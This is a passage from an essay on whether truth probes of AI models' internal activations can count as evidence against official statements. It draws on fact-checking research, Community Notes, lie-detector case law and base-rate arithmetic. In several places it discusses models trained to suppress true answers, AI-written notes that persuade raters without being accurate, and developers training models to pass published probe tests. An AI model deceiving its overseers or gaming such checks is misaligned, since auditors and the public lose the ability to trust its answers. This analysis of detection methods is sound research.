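Federal contract terms can also affect the models the public uses. R Street argues that companies generally cannot build a separate model for each state, so the strictest state's rules spread to the rest. The federal government is a large enough customer to have a similar effect if developers find it cheaper to train one model for everyone. Developers can avoid some of this by giving the government's version its own system prompt, and the order lets vendors meet its requirement for transparency about ideological judgments by disclosing the prompt. The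 Supreme Court has placed some limits on the government's use of funding as leverage. In 2013 it held that the government could not require health groups to adopt a policy against prostitution as their own belief in return for AIDS funding. That case concerned grants, and courts have not yet settled how it applies to AI contracts.

### China's content rules

China's government sets content standards for AI directly. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values". Their services may not generate content that incites subversion of state power, damages the national image or undermines national unity. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms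 with the authorities.

An April 2023 draft of the measures would also have required generated content to be true and accurate. The final version requires providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy and reliability, which is more realistic for a technology that makes mistakes. But accuracy does not excuse content that the political rules forbid, so a correct account of the Tiananmen Square killings could still break them.

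Under the FTC's proposal, a company could avoid liability by disclosing its model's objectives, and it could ask a court to reject the agency's theory. A Chinese provider cannot make forbidden content lawful by adding a notice to it. The FTC's approach would move closer to China's if the agency judged the answers themselves and companies changed their models to satisfy it without going to court.

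A probe would also serve a different purpose under the Chinese rules, which govern what a service generates. A model that represents a forbidden claim as true can comply as long as it never states the claim. An American regulator might treat that mismatch as evidence of deception, while a Chinese regulator could treat it as a sign that the training had worked, or as a reason to order more training in case the model stated the claim later.

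## What did fact-checking and content moderation teach about deciding disputed facts?

Professional fact-checkers nearly always agree on plain falsehoods, but they agree much less on ambiguous claims. Social media companies imposed penalties based on such judgments, and Facebook had to withdraw one rule because the question it covered was less settled than the company had assumed. X and later Meta adopted a system that publishes a correction only when people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This system needs no person or body to settle disputes, but it leaves most disputed posts without a correction.

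### The dispute over method

Fact-checkers compare a public statement with the evidence and often give it a rating such as "half true". Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, argued that fact-checkers treat political facts as far less open to interpretation than they are. They objected to ratings of predictions, which nobody can yet check, and of claims about causes, which experts often dispute. They also objected to how fact-checkers select claims. If a fact-checker picks the statements that sound most doubtful, a politician's tally of "false" ratings is weak evidence of how honest that politician usually is.

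They also objected to giving a single rating to a statement that contains several claims. If a candidate says that crime has doubled and that the mayor cut the police budget, and only the budget claim is true, a rating of "half true" describes neither claim.

Nieminen and Sankari (2021), in *Checking PolitiFact's Fact-Checks*, examined a random sample of 858 checks. PolitiFact had given a single rating to a statement with several claims in 279 of them (33 percent), and 92 checks (11 percent) dealt with claims that the researchers considered uncheckable, such as forecasts and vague statements. They still judged that PolitiFact did well overall. Rating each claim separately can also miss a fault in how the claims are combined, such as when a politician compares two salary figures that are each correct but not comparable.

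In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn their examples from several organisations, some of which did not check facts regularly, and had not counted how often the faults occurred. She presented a study in which fact-checkers reached highly consistent verdicts. She answered the criticism of how fact-checkers select claims by arguing that fact-checks exist to inform people about particular claims, not to show who lies most.

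In his rejoinder *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, Uscinski (2015) pointed out that fact-checkers might agree because they share a political bias. He is right that this is possible, since agreement measures consistency, not accuracy. But showing that they do share a bias would take other evidence, such as a set of verdicts that later proved wrong in the same political direction.

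*Anatomy of a Fact Check* (2017) defends fact-checking by describing how fact-checkers work. They ask the speaker for evidence, trace where the claim came from, consult experts and publish their sources, so a reader who rejects the rating can still inspect the reasoning. According to Nieminen and Sankari's summary of that research, fact-checkers prefer data from nonpartisan sources, ideally government agencies. Relying on such data works well when a politician misquotes the unemployment rate, but it helps much less when people dispute whether the agency's own figure is right.

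### How often fact-checkers agree

In the largest comparison, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, collected 22,349 articles that Snopes and PolitiFact published between 2016 and August 2022. Software found 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also checked, about 6 percent of the Snopes total. The two gave identical ratings to 521 of them (69.6 percent). The researchers then read the other 228 to find out why the ratings differed:

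| Reason for the difference | Claims |
|---|---|
| Snopes has more rating categories | 98 |
| The two focused on different parts of the issue | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes checked earlier and called the claim unproven | 13 |
| The verdicts contradicted each other | 1 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that agreement is high, with one real conflict in 749 claims. That count favors the fact-checkers because it excludes 59 differences of focus, which involve the kind of judgment that critics object to. One example is the claim that members of Congress had voted themselves a 21 percent pay rise. Snopes rated it false because their salaries had not changed since 2009, while PolitiFact rated it mostly false because their office budgets had gone up. The disagreement rate is 73 in 692, or about 11 percent, if we leave out the 57 mismatched claims and count differences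 of focus and timing as disagreements.

An earlier study, Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), reported less agreement. It compared PolitiFact with the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential election. The sample had 1,178 articles from PolitiFact and 325 from the *Post*, and Lee and colleagues note in an appendix that only 77 claims overlapped. The two fact-checkers gave the same rating to 49 of the 77, according to The Washington Stand's *Studies Show Professional Fact-Checking Is Subjective* (2024), an article from a conservative advocacy group. Cohen's kappa was 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Lim found good agreement on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less in the range from "half true" to "mostly false".

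*Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) found the same pattern in checks of Donald Trump's statements as president. The *Post* and PolitiFact nearly always agreed on whether a statement was false, but their ratings of how false it was correlated at only 0.45. Statements that PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", its lowest rating, almost always got the *Post*'s worst rating too, but the *Post*'s ratings of "half true" statements looked random. The *Post*'s database listed only false and misleading statements, so the study could test agreement on true ones only indirectly, by checking whether statements that PolitiFact had rated true or mostly true appeared in the database. Of 64 such statements, one did.

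Fact-checkers agree on plain falsehoods because one record is usually enough to refute them. For an ambiguous claim, they must first decide what the speaker meant to imply and how much missing context matters. A minister might say "we cut unemployment by a third" after the rate fell from 6 to 4 percent. The figure is right, but if the rate had already been falling for years, one checker may call the statement true and another may call it misleading because the minister took credit for an existing trend. Lim suggests that politicians sometimes choose ambiguous wording on purpose.

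Professional fact-checkers often disagree with one another, especially about politics. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), three professional fact-checkers researched 207 articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. All three chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for 49.3 percent of the articles. The average correlation between their accuracy ratings was 0.69 on non-political articles and 0.56 on political ones. These articles were harder to judge than typical news because Facebook had deliberately oversampled doubtful material, but they were the kind its fact-checking programme had to handle.

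### The "man-made" virus on Facebook

Early in the pandemic, Facebook left most judgments about COVID-19 claims to outside fact-checkers. It put warning labels on posts they rated false and showed those posts to fewer people. It removed only misinformation that could cause imminent physical harm, such as the claim that drinking bleach cures the virus.

On February 8, 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health organisations, Facebook widened its removal policy to cover the claim that COVID-19 "is man-made or manufactured". The change was recorded in a later addition to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020). Facebook listed the claim as debunked, alongside the claim that vaccines cause autism, and could remove accounts that kept sharing such claims.

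The scientific consensus behind the rule soon weakened. On February 9, a joint team of WHO and Chinese experts called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely", but at the end of March the WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses remained open. In May, 18 scientists published a letter in *Science* calling for a proper investigation of both natural and laboratory origins. On May 26, President Biden told US intelligence agencies to look into the question again. Facebook dropped the rule amid these developments, citing "ongoing investigations" and its consultations with public health experts (Morris, 2021, *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made*).

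Over those 107 days, scientists and officials became less confident in ruling out that the virus was man-made, although nobody had proved that it was. Facebook had mistakenly treated a claim without good evidence as one that experts had refuted.

The wording of Facebook's rule added to the problem. The rule mentioned only a "man-made or manufactured" virus, but a virus can escape from a laboratory without anyone having made it, for instance if researchers collected it from bats. A moderator who saw a post saying "it came from the Wuhan lab" therefore had to guess which claim the writer meant.

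Fact-checkers had made a similar mistake. In September 2020, PolitiFact gave its worst rating to a claim that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. It withdrew the fact-check in May 2021, explaining that its sources had said nobody could have manipulated the virus and that scientists now disputed this.

Facebook does not appear to have published how many posts it removed under this rule, so the scale of the direct harm is unknown. Users lost posts about a question that was still open, and other people could not read those posts alongside a rebuttal. The affair also damaged the company's credibility. In July 2021, its head of global affairs, Nick Clegg, asked colleagues why they had removed the claim instead of labelling it or showing it to fewer people. An employee replied that they had been "under pressure from the administration and others" and should not have done it, according to emails quoted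 by Reason (2023). That is one employee's explanation, but Clegg was right to ask about the alternatives, because a company can remove a label as soon as the evidence changes, but by then the debate has already gone on without the deleted posts.

The origin of the virus is still disputed. In January 2025, the CIA judged a research-related origin more likely, but with low confidence. It had reanalysed existing intelligence and still considered both origins plausible (Fortune, 2025). The Trump administration has officially adopted the laboratory theory (Terra Daily). WHO (2025) says that all hypotheses must remain open because China and others have not shared much of the necessary information. In Nature's *COVID's origins* (2026), 23 of the 27 original members of the WHO's advisory group wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence favours an animal source. A platform that enforced official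 positions would have to choose between the White House's and the WHO's, and neither matches Facebook's rule of February 2021.

### The end of Meta's US programme

Meta, Facebook's parent company, had by then built the largest system for acting on fact-checks. In April 2020 alone, Facebook put warnings on about 50 million posts based on roughly 7,500 articles, because software could find copies of a claim once a fact-checker had rated it. Rosen reported that 95 percent of the time, people who saw a warning did not go on to view the post. Because the software applied ratings to copies, one wrong rating could affect thousands of posts.

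In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. He said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. Fact-checkers answered that they had only rated claims, while Meta had decided what happened to the posts. Allen and colleagues cite a survey in which 70 percent of Republicans and half of all Americans considered fact-checkers biased. The survey shows that distrust was widespread, but not whether the ratings were biased, and Meta published no analysis showing that they had been wrong more often for one party.

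Meta ended the US programme in April 2025 and replaced it with notes written by users, based on X's system. It said that a note would not reduce how many people saw a post. In September 2025, Rosen reported that contributors had written about 15,000 notes and that Meta had published 6 percent of them, or roughly 900. That is far fewer than the 50 million labels of April 2020, although the two figures measure different things.

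The change also hurt fact-checkers financially, since many relied on platforms for income. In a survey of more than 100 fact-checking organisations cited in Reporters' Lab's *2026 census*, three-quarters described themselves as financially vulnerable or in crisis. More than a third had cut staff the year before, though most fact-checking projects have kept going.

### Community Notes

Twitter, now X, began testing Birdwatch in January 2021 and later renamed it Community Notes. Volunteers write short notes to add context to posts and rate each other's notes. The system uses a method researchers call bridging, which selects notes that people with opposing views rate as helpful. It doesn't use a simple majority vote because that would let the larger political camp publish whatever it liked.

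Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, who developed the method, set out the core model in *Birdwatch* (2022). It predicts how rater u will rate note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the overall mean, which is the same for every rating.
- i_u is the rater term. It is high for people who rate most notes as helpful.
- i_n is the note term, the part of a note's support that viewpoint does not explain.
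- f_u and f_n are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs.

The system uses no data on anyone's party. It starts with arbitrary values and adjusts them all to minimize the error in its predicted ratings plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is heavier on the note term than on the viewpoint factors, so the model attributes support to a shared viewpoint where possible. In the published version, a note with enough ratings appears to all users if its note term reaches 0.40.

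Suppose 90 raters have a viewpoint factor of −1 and 10 have a factor of +1. Assume also that the overall mean is 0.3, all rater terms are zero, and the penalty is small enough to ignore.

| | Average rating from the 90 | Average rating from the 10 | Average of all 100 | Note term | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.20 | No |
| Note B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.55 | Yes |

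For note A, the model must satisfy 0.3 + i_n − f_n = 1 for the large group and 0.3 + i_n + f_n = 0 for the small one, so f_n = −0.5 and i_n = 0.2. Note A has slightly more support overall, but viewpoint explains most of it. For note B, the same steps give f_n = −0.05 and i_n = 0.55.

There is independent evidence that mixed groups of ordinary people can judge news well. Allen and colleagues recruited 1,128 Americans to rate the same 207 articles from the headline and opening lines. The average rating of a politically balanced group of 8 to 12 people matched the fact-checkers' ratings about as closely as the fact-checkers' ratings matched one another. However, the researchers assigned articles to participants at random, while volunteers on X choose what to write about and rate.

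Bridging measures whether both sides find a note acceptable, which is not quite the same as whether it is correct. Both sides may share a mistake, or one side may reject an accurate note. The second problem is probably more common on political subjects. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. X did not show the notes to all users for 209 of these posts (74 percent). That figure depends on the group's own judgment of which notes were accurate.

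The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas analysed about 1.7 million notes written up to March 2025 and found that more than 90 percent had never reached the public. For those that did, the average delay fell from over 100 days in 2022 to about 14 days in 2025. A few very slow notes can raise that average a lot, but most posts get nearly all their attention within a day or two. Other researchers found that a note cut later reposts by almost half, so notes do work when they arrive in time.

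X has turned to AI to increase the supply of Community Notes. In July 2025, it began a pilot in which AI systems write notes and human raters decide which to publish, and in February 2026 it started testing notes that an AI drafts and contributors help revise. Li, De and colleagues (2025), who include members of the Community Notes team, warn in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that AI systems might learn to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate. Drafting notes with AI also does nothing to make opposing raters agree, so it may help least on the most contested posts.

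### Does unequal flagging show bias?

Both professional and crowd systems act against American conservatives more often than against liberals. *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions* (Mosleh, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of those who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag and 4.5 percent of those who had shared a pro-Biden one. The pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. This was true when politically balanced groups of ordinary people rated the sites, and even when all the raters were Republicans.

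The study shows that a neutral rule could have produced unequal suspensions, but not that Twitter's rules were neutral, because the researchers could not see why Twitter had suspended each account. They also judged each link by the overall quality of its site, although a low-quality site can publish an accurate article.

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation on X's Community Notes*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) examined posts that had received a published note calling them misleading. They found that 2.3 times as many of these posts came from Republicans as from Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among X's users. Biased raters are an unlikely explanation, because a note needs support from raters on both sides to be published. But volunteers choose which posts to write notes about, and they may concentrate on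 prominent accounts or on subjects where one party makes more mistakes. The result therefore may not hold for everything the two parties say.

The number of claims a fact-checker flags from each party cannot show whether the checker is biased. In an invented example, two parties each publish 1,000 claims, and a checker flags 98 from party A and 51 from party B. Perhaps A made 100 false claims and B made 40, and the checker caught 80 percent of the false claims and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the true ones for both parties. Or perhaps each party made 50 false claims, and the checker caught 40 from each but wrongly flagged 58 true claims from A and only 11 from B. The checker is biased only in the second case, but someone has to establish which claims were true to tell the two cases apart. The same limit applies to the liberal lean that Kozlowski and colleagues found in probe readings.

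### What carries over to probes

The complaint about selection also applies to probes, because the people running a probe choose which claims to score, how to word them and which readings to publish. An auditor could score 500 claims and publish only the 20 that embarrass a ministry, and every published reading would still be genuine. The auditor can guard against this by publishing the list of claims, or the rule for sampling them, before running the probe. A probe can also score every claim on such a list with little effort, which human fact-checkers cannot do.

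Uscinski and Butler's complaint about combined claims applies more strongly to probes, because a fact-checker normally explains which part of a "half true" statement is wrong, while a probe gives only a score. An auditor who splits a statement before scoring it should also score what the whole statement implies, as the salary example shows.

Agreement between probes calls for the same caution as agreement between fact-checkers, because probes can share errors that come from their labels or from the models' training text. Such an error could persist even after its source is corrected. If a developer had used PolitiFact's verdicts as labels in 2020, the probe would have learned to classify the claim that the virus was man-made as false, and would have continued to do so after PolitiFact withdrew its check. Every published reading should therefore have a date and a record of the labels used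 to train the probe. Training a model on the readings would be harder to undo than Facebook's removals, because the developer would have to retrain the model rather than just change a rule.

Bridging is hard to apply to truth probes. One could run a probe under a liberal and a conservative persona and accept only readings that agree, but both personas come from one model with one set of training data. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between two groups of people with separate experiences and interests. People with opposing views could instead use bridging to choose the labels for training and testing a probe. They would probably agree on many plain facts but few contested ones, which would leave the probe untested on the claims that matter most here.

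Fact-checkers can rarely tell whether a false statement is a lie, and Uscinski and Butler criticised some of them for using the word "lie" without evidence of intent. Probes may have an advantage here, because an auditor with a probe that worked well could report that a model's answer was insincere and leave people who can examine the evidence to judge its accuracy.

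## When should an instrument or an expert count against an official statement?

An instrument's result should count against an official statement only if someone has measured how often the instrument errs on that kind of claim. An expert's opinion should count only if outsiders can check the expert's competence and independence. Nobody has reliable error rates for truth probes on political subjects, and a probe's reading depends on the texts its model was trained on. Courts offer the closest precedent for using truth probes, because they have spent a century deciding how to treat lie detectors.

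### A century of lie detectors in court

James Frye, a murder defendant who had retracted a confession, wanted an expert to testify about a test that inferred lying from changes in blood pressure. The trial judge refused to allow it. On appeal, the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Frye v. United States* (1923), holding that a scientific method must have "gained general acceptance" in its field before courts admit expert testimony based on it. According to *Frye's Backstory* (2014), some jurisdictions still use that standard, but one based on Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has largely replaced it.

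The newer standard comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told trial judges to check the reliability of expert evidence themselves. In *United States v. Lorne Semrau*, Judge Stranch (2012) lists the factors that judges normally consider: whether anyone has tested or could test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it.

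Five years after *Daubert*, the Supreme Court upheld a military rule that bans all polygraph evidence. The case concerned Edward Scheffer, an airman and drug informant who tested positive for methamphetamine, although an Air Force polygraph examiner had found no deception when he denied using drugs. Justice Thomas (1998), in *United States v. Scheffer*, found "simply no consensus" that polygraphs are reliable. He cited laboratory studies in which a common technique was about 87 percent accurate, and a review of field studies in which it was little better than a coin toss.

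Thomas also argued that polygraph evidence intrudes on the jury's job of deciding who is truthful, but only three other justices joined that part of the opinion. Justice Kennedy and three colleagues rejected the argument because it underrates jurors. They still voted to uphold the ban, since experts and courts disagreed in good faith about the polygraph's reliability. The argument about the jury's job therefore has less legal support than the one about reliability.

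In his dissent, Justice Stevens pointed out that the military routinely relies on polygraphs for other official decisions. Thomas replied that the government mostly uses them to screen staff, where the consequences are less severe than in a criminal trial. But screening has problems too. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) called the evidence on the polygraph's validity "scanty and scientifically weak". According to CBS News, Stephen Fienberg, who chaired the committee behind the report, warned that overconfidence in the test could lead agencies to neglect other safeguards.

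Prosecutors accused Lorne Semrau, a psychologist whose companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes, of billing for more expensive services than his doctors had recorded. His expert on brain scans, Steven Laken, ran a company that sold lie detection by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in the brain. Laken reported laboratory accuracy of 86 to 97 percent, although one of his later studies found only 71 percent. Volunteers in such studies typically pretended to steal something, such as a ring or a watch, and could earn a little money if the scan missed their lie. Nobody had measured the error rate for people who faced prison over events years earlier. Judge Stranch doubted that anyone could, because only Semrau knew whether he was lying.

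The first scan indicated that Semrau was truthful about the billing codes, and the second that he was deceptive about another set of charges. Laken blamed fatigue, repeated the second test with shorter questions and got a truthful result. The appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the scan evidence. A fourth scan might have reversed the result again. The prosecutors had not known about the tests, so Semrau could have withheld an unfavorable result. The scans gave only an overall verdict, not a finding on any particular answer. A month before the appeals ruling, a Maryland judge had excluded fMRI evidence from a murder trial under the older *Frye* standard, according to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection*.

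### The same tests applied to truth probes

Models are easier to test than people. Researchers can instruct a model to lie, or train it to hide a fact, and then check whether the probe detects it. They can repeat the test thousands of times on identical copies. But a lie told at a researcher's request is staged, like the pretend thefts in lie-detector studies, and a probe that detects it may miss an answer that a developer's training has suppressed. An auditor can't look up what a model internally represents about a disputed election and has to infer it from other evidence, such as the facts the model states after honesty training.

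Because probes are easy to rerun, a developer can also report only the convenient results. Suppose a developer tries three probes on an insincere model, and each has a 30 percent chance of wrongly clearing it. If their errors are independent, at least one will clear the model about 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³). Announcing the test in advance and letting the other side take part, the remedy for Laken's third scan, would work here too.

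American judges have drafted more specific tests for AI evidence. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a draft federal Rule 707, unrelated to the military rule with the same number. It covers AI output that a party offers without an expert witness. A judge would consider, among other things:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
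- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system

A probe trained on sentences about cities and films would probably fail the first two tests if a lawyer used it on answers about election fraud. It might do better on the third, since the formula is short and anyone with the model's activations can recalculate the score. According to the draft's accompanying note, judges should usually exclude a process that nobody can explain, unless validation studies show a low error rate. Researchers can fully explain a probe's arithmetic but still disagree about why it separates true statements from false ones, so whether a judge admits the probe would probably depend on validation studies.

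The committee did not advance the draft in May 2026, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. This matters less for probes than for most AI tools, because a party would almost certainly need an expert to explain a probe's reading. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) quotes an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that experts must already show that the AI tools they rely on are reliable.

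General acceptance depends on whose opinion counts. The *Frye* court looked to physiologists and psychologists in general, and a court assessing a probe should likewise look beyond the people who build probes. Most researchers would probably accept that linear probes can separate simple true statements from simple false ones, but they do not agree on whether a reading shows what a model believes.

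The objection that a test usurps the fact-finder's role is weaker for probes than for polygraphs. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual* advises prosecutors to argue that jurors can judge a witness's credibility from demeanour, bias and the plausibility of the story. A chatbot has no demeanour, and it can sound equally confident whether or not its answer matches what its internal states represent as true. Jurors may therefore need more help judging a model's credibility than a human witness's.

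A bigger danger is that people will treat a finding about sincerity as a finding about the facts. In a footnote, Thomas described a polygraph examiner's opinion as that of "a witness with no knowledge about any of the facts" of the alleged crime. Laken conceded that a scan shows only whether people believe what they are saying during the test. When a probe's reading contradicts a labour ministry's statement, the reading may be good evidence about the model, but it adds no new data from employers.

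Vague claims add to the problem. The National Research Council noted that people in security screening may think they are lying when their answers are factually true, because nobody has defined what would justify a "yes". The claim "immigration raises crime" is also poorly defined, so a probe's error rate on it would mean little.

### How many flags would be correct?

Laken told the court that fMRI had a "huge false positive problem". In one study, the scans correctly classified only 6 percent of truthful people. His report on Semrau treated this figure as the chance that a positive result was accurate, and a statistician, Peter Imrey, testified that this was mathematically wrong. The chance that someone who fails the test is lying depends on how often truthful people fail it, how often liars fail it, and what share of the people tested are lying. *More on Semrau* (2012), a commentary on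 the ruling, welcomed the court's recognition that two numbers are needed to describe a test's errors.

Suppose a developer's training has suppressed the true answer in 2 percent of a model's 10,000 answers, and a probe catches 80 percent of those. The table compares two false positive rates, such as a probe might have on ordinary chat and on political topics:

| | 1% false positive rate | 10% false positive rate |
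|---|---|---|
| Suppressed answers flagged (of 200) | 160 | 160 |
| Honest answers flagged (of 9,800) | 98 | 980 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 62% | 14% |

The probe catches the same number of suppressed answers in both cases, but at the higher false positive rate, six out of seven flags are wrong. An auditor who measured the false positive rate on ordinary chat and then applied the probe to political answers would expect the results in the left-hand column but might get those in the right-hand column. With the larger Qwen3 model, the false positive rate on political answers was even higher.

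For 90 percent of flags to be correct, the probe could wrongly flag at most about 18 of the 9,800 honest answers, a false positive rate below 0.2 percent. Demonstrating a rate that low at the usual 95 percent confidence level would take about 1,500 honest political answers with no false flags, and someone would first have to establish that all 1,500 were honest.

A second check can help if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose the auditor also asks the model about each flagged answer, and this catches 80 percent of the suppressed answers and wrongly flags 8 percent of the honest ones. At the 10 percent false positive rate, both checks would flag 128 suppressed and about 78 honest answers, raising the share of correct flags back to 62 percent. But both checks rely on the same model, so their errors probably overlap and the real gain would be smaller.

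Probes could be more useful for estimating how common suppression is. In the right-hand column, the probe flags 1,140 answers, or 11.4 percent. Subtracting the 10 percent false positive rate and dividing by 0.70, the difference between the probe's true and false positive rates, gives the correct figure of 2 percent. But a small error in the assumed false positive rate can change the result substantially. An auditor who wrongly believed the rate was 11 percent would get an estimate of about 0.6 percent. The estimate also does not show which answers were suppressed, so it could support an investigation of a developer but could not settle a dispute over one statement.

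### Can a probe count as an expert?

Laypeople often have to choose between experts whose reasoning they cannot follow. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman described five kinds of evidence they can use: the arguments the experts make against each other, how many other experts agree, what qualified outsiders think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

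A probe produces only a score, without supporting arguments. The model can generate arguments on request, but they may be unrelated to the activations that produced the score. The people who choose the probe's labels and threshold may have career or party interests, even though the probe itself has none. Independent validation could serve as the outsiders' opinion. A track record would be the most persuasive evidence, because laypeople can check it without understanding the method. Goldman gives the example of an astronomer who predicts an eclipse, which anyone can later observe. Probes have such a record on plain facts, but not on claims that were politically contested when the probes scored them.

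Agreement among experts is easy to overrate. Goldman argued that a guru's followers add nothing to the guru's word if they would repeat it whether or not it was true. Each extra opinion multiplies the odds that a claim is true by

P(the expert agrees | the claim is true) / P(the expert agrees | the claim is false),

where both probabilities take account of the opinions already heard. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 1, and an economist who is right 80 percent of the time endorses a claim. The odds rise to 4 to 1. A second economist who is equally good and works independently raises them to 16 to 1. If the second one merely copies the first, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

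A probe's reading on an economic claim is closer to a copied opinion. The model learned from articles by economists, ministries and newspapers, so someone who has read the best of them gains little from the probe. A model could conceivably combine thousands of scattered reports into a judgment that no single writer had reached. If so, auditors could use the probe's reading as a lead and look for the reports themselves, which would be better evidence. A working probe would provide new evidence about whether the model is sincere, because no published text records what the model represents as true.

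Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) argues that ordinary citizens with internet access can judge whom to trust on scientific questions. She tells them to check an expert's training and standing in the relevant field, honesty, and willingness to answer criticism, and then whether the most qualified people agree. Warning signs include conflicts of interest, avoiding peer review, and repeating a refuted claim without addressing the objections to it. A probe cannot answer criticism, so its operators would have to. Anderson's checks are also useful for judging official bodies.

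### Official positions that changed

On March 28, 2020, the WHO said on Twitter that COVID-19 "is NOT airborne". It held that the virus spread mainly through droplets that soon fall to the ground. In July 2020, 239 scientists backed an open letter urging health authorities to recognise that smaller particles could carry the virus through indoor air. The WHO then acknowledged that this might happen, but it did not plainly describe the virus as airborne on its website until late 2021. Anyone who deferred to the official position would have underestimated the value of ventilation for many months.

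Deferring to a truth probe would probably have worked no better. The training data for a model built in the spring of 2020 would have included many news articles and health notices repeating the WHO's claim, so a probe might well have given the claim a high reading. The scientists who disagreed had experimental evidence and expertise in how particles move through air. Laypeople had reason to take them seriously even before the WHO changed its position, much as they later had reason to take dissent about the origin of the virus seriously.

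The firing of the US labour statistics chief raises a different difficulty. On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000, lowering the June figure from 147,000 to 14,000. President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and called the numbers rigged, without giving evidence. The bureau routinely revises its estimates because some employers answer its survey late, but these revisions were unusually large.

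The president and the bureau disagreed, so "the official position" could have meant either one's. A probe could also have contradicted the new figure only because the model's training data ended in July, when the June figure was still 147,000. The bureau's willingness to revise its figures is a reason to trust it, since its methods are public and outsiders can see how new responses changed the result.

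In November 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its web page on vaccines and autism. The page had said that vaccines do not cause autism. The new text called this "not an evidence-based claim" on the grounds that studies had not ruled out a link. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the *New York Times* that he had ordered the change. Several very large studies had looked for a link and found none. The new standard would also make it impossible to call any product free of any harm, since no study can exclude every possible effect.

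When the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism, a model's output that vaccines do not cause autism would have stopped matching the agency's position, even though neither the model's activations nor the scientific evidence had changed. A rule that models must match official positions would have required retraining the model to be less accurate. The studies are still a much stronger argument against the new page than the probe's reading, which is a poor one because it partly reflects how often older text repeated the CDC's previous position.

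An official statement deserves more weight when the agency that issued it publishes its data, answers critics and changes its position for reasons that outsiders can check. The labour bureau met that standard in August 2025, and the CDC's new page did not. The WHO eventually corrected its position, but it had first stated its claim with more certainty than the evidence justified.

### Being right and having authority

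Even a perfectly accurate probe would lack the authority to settle a political dispute. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund put the general objection this way: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know better than a patient which operation would help, but that knowledge does not entitle the doctor to operate without consent. A laboratory whose probe had never been wrong would still need a law, a contract or some other accepted arrangement before it could make a ministry or a rival company act on the readings.

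An official measure or decision can also have authority when people doubt that it is right. The US government adjusts Social Security pensions using a price index from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Pensioners who think the index understates inflation still receive the adjustment based on it because the law names that index, though they can campaign to change the law. In *Scheffer*, the Supreme Court decided that the president could ban polygraph evidence from military trials. Justice Kennedy accepted the president's authority to impose the ban and voted to uphold it, even though he doubted that it was wise.

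Many political philosophers, including John Rawls, argue that people who exercise power over others owe them a public justification, meaning reasons that reasonable people who disagree could still accept. "The probe returned 0.1" is not such a reason, because critics cannot assess it. An auditor could give a better reason by publishing the exact wording of the claim, a threshold chosen in advance, and the probe's error rate on similar claims that both sides regard as settled. A ministry might still reject the finding, but it would have to say which step was wrong, and others could check its objection.

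Publishing these details could, however, help developers train their models to pass the test. An auditor could reduce this risk by keeping some of the test claims secret until after the measurement and then publishing them with the results.

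## Who could capture the process, and at which points?

A model's developer has the most opportunities to capture the use of a truth probe. The developer chooses the training text and, if the model is closed, decides who can read the activations and what they may publish. An auditor can capture the process with less effort, by trying several probes and reporting the one with the convenient reading. Governments mostly act by pressuring companies and fact-checkers.

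### What counts as capture

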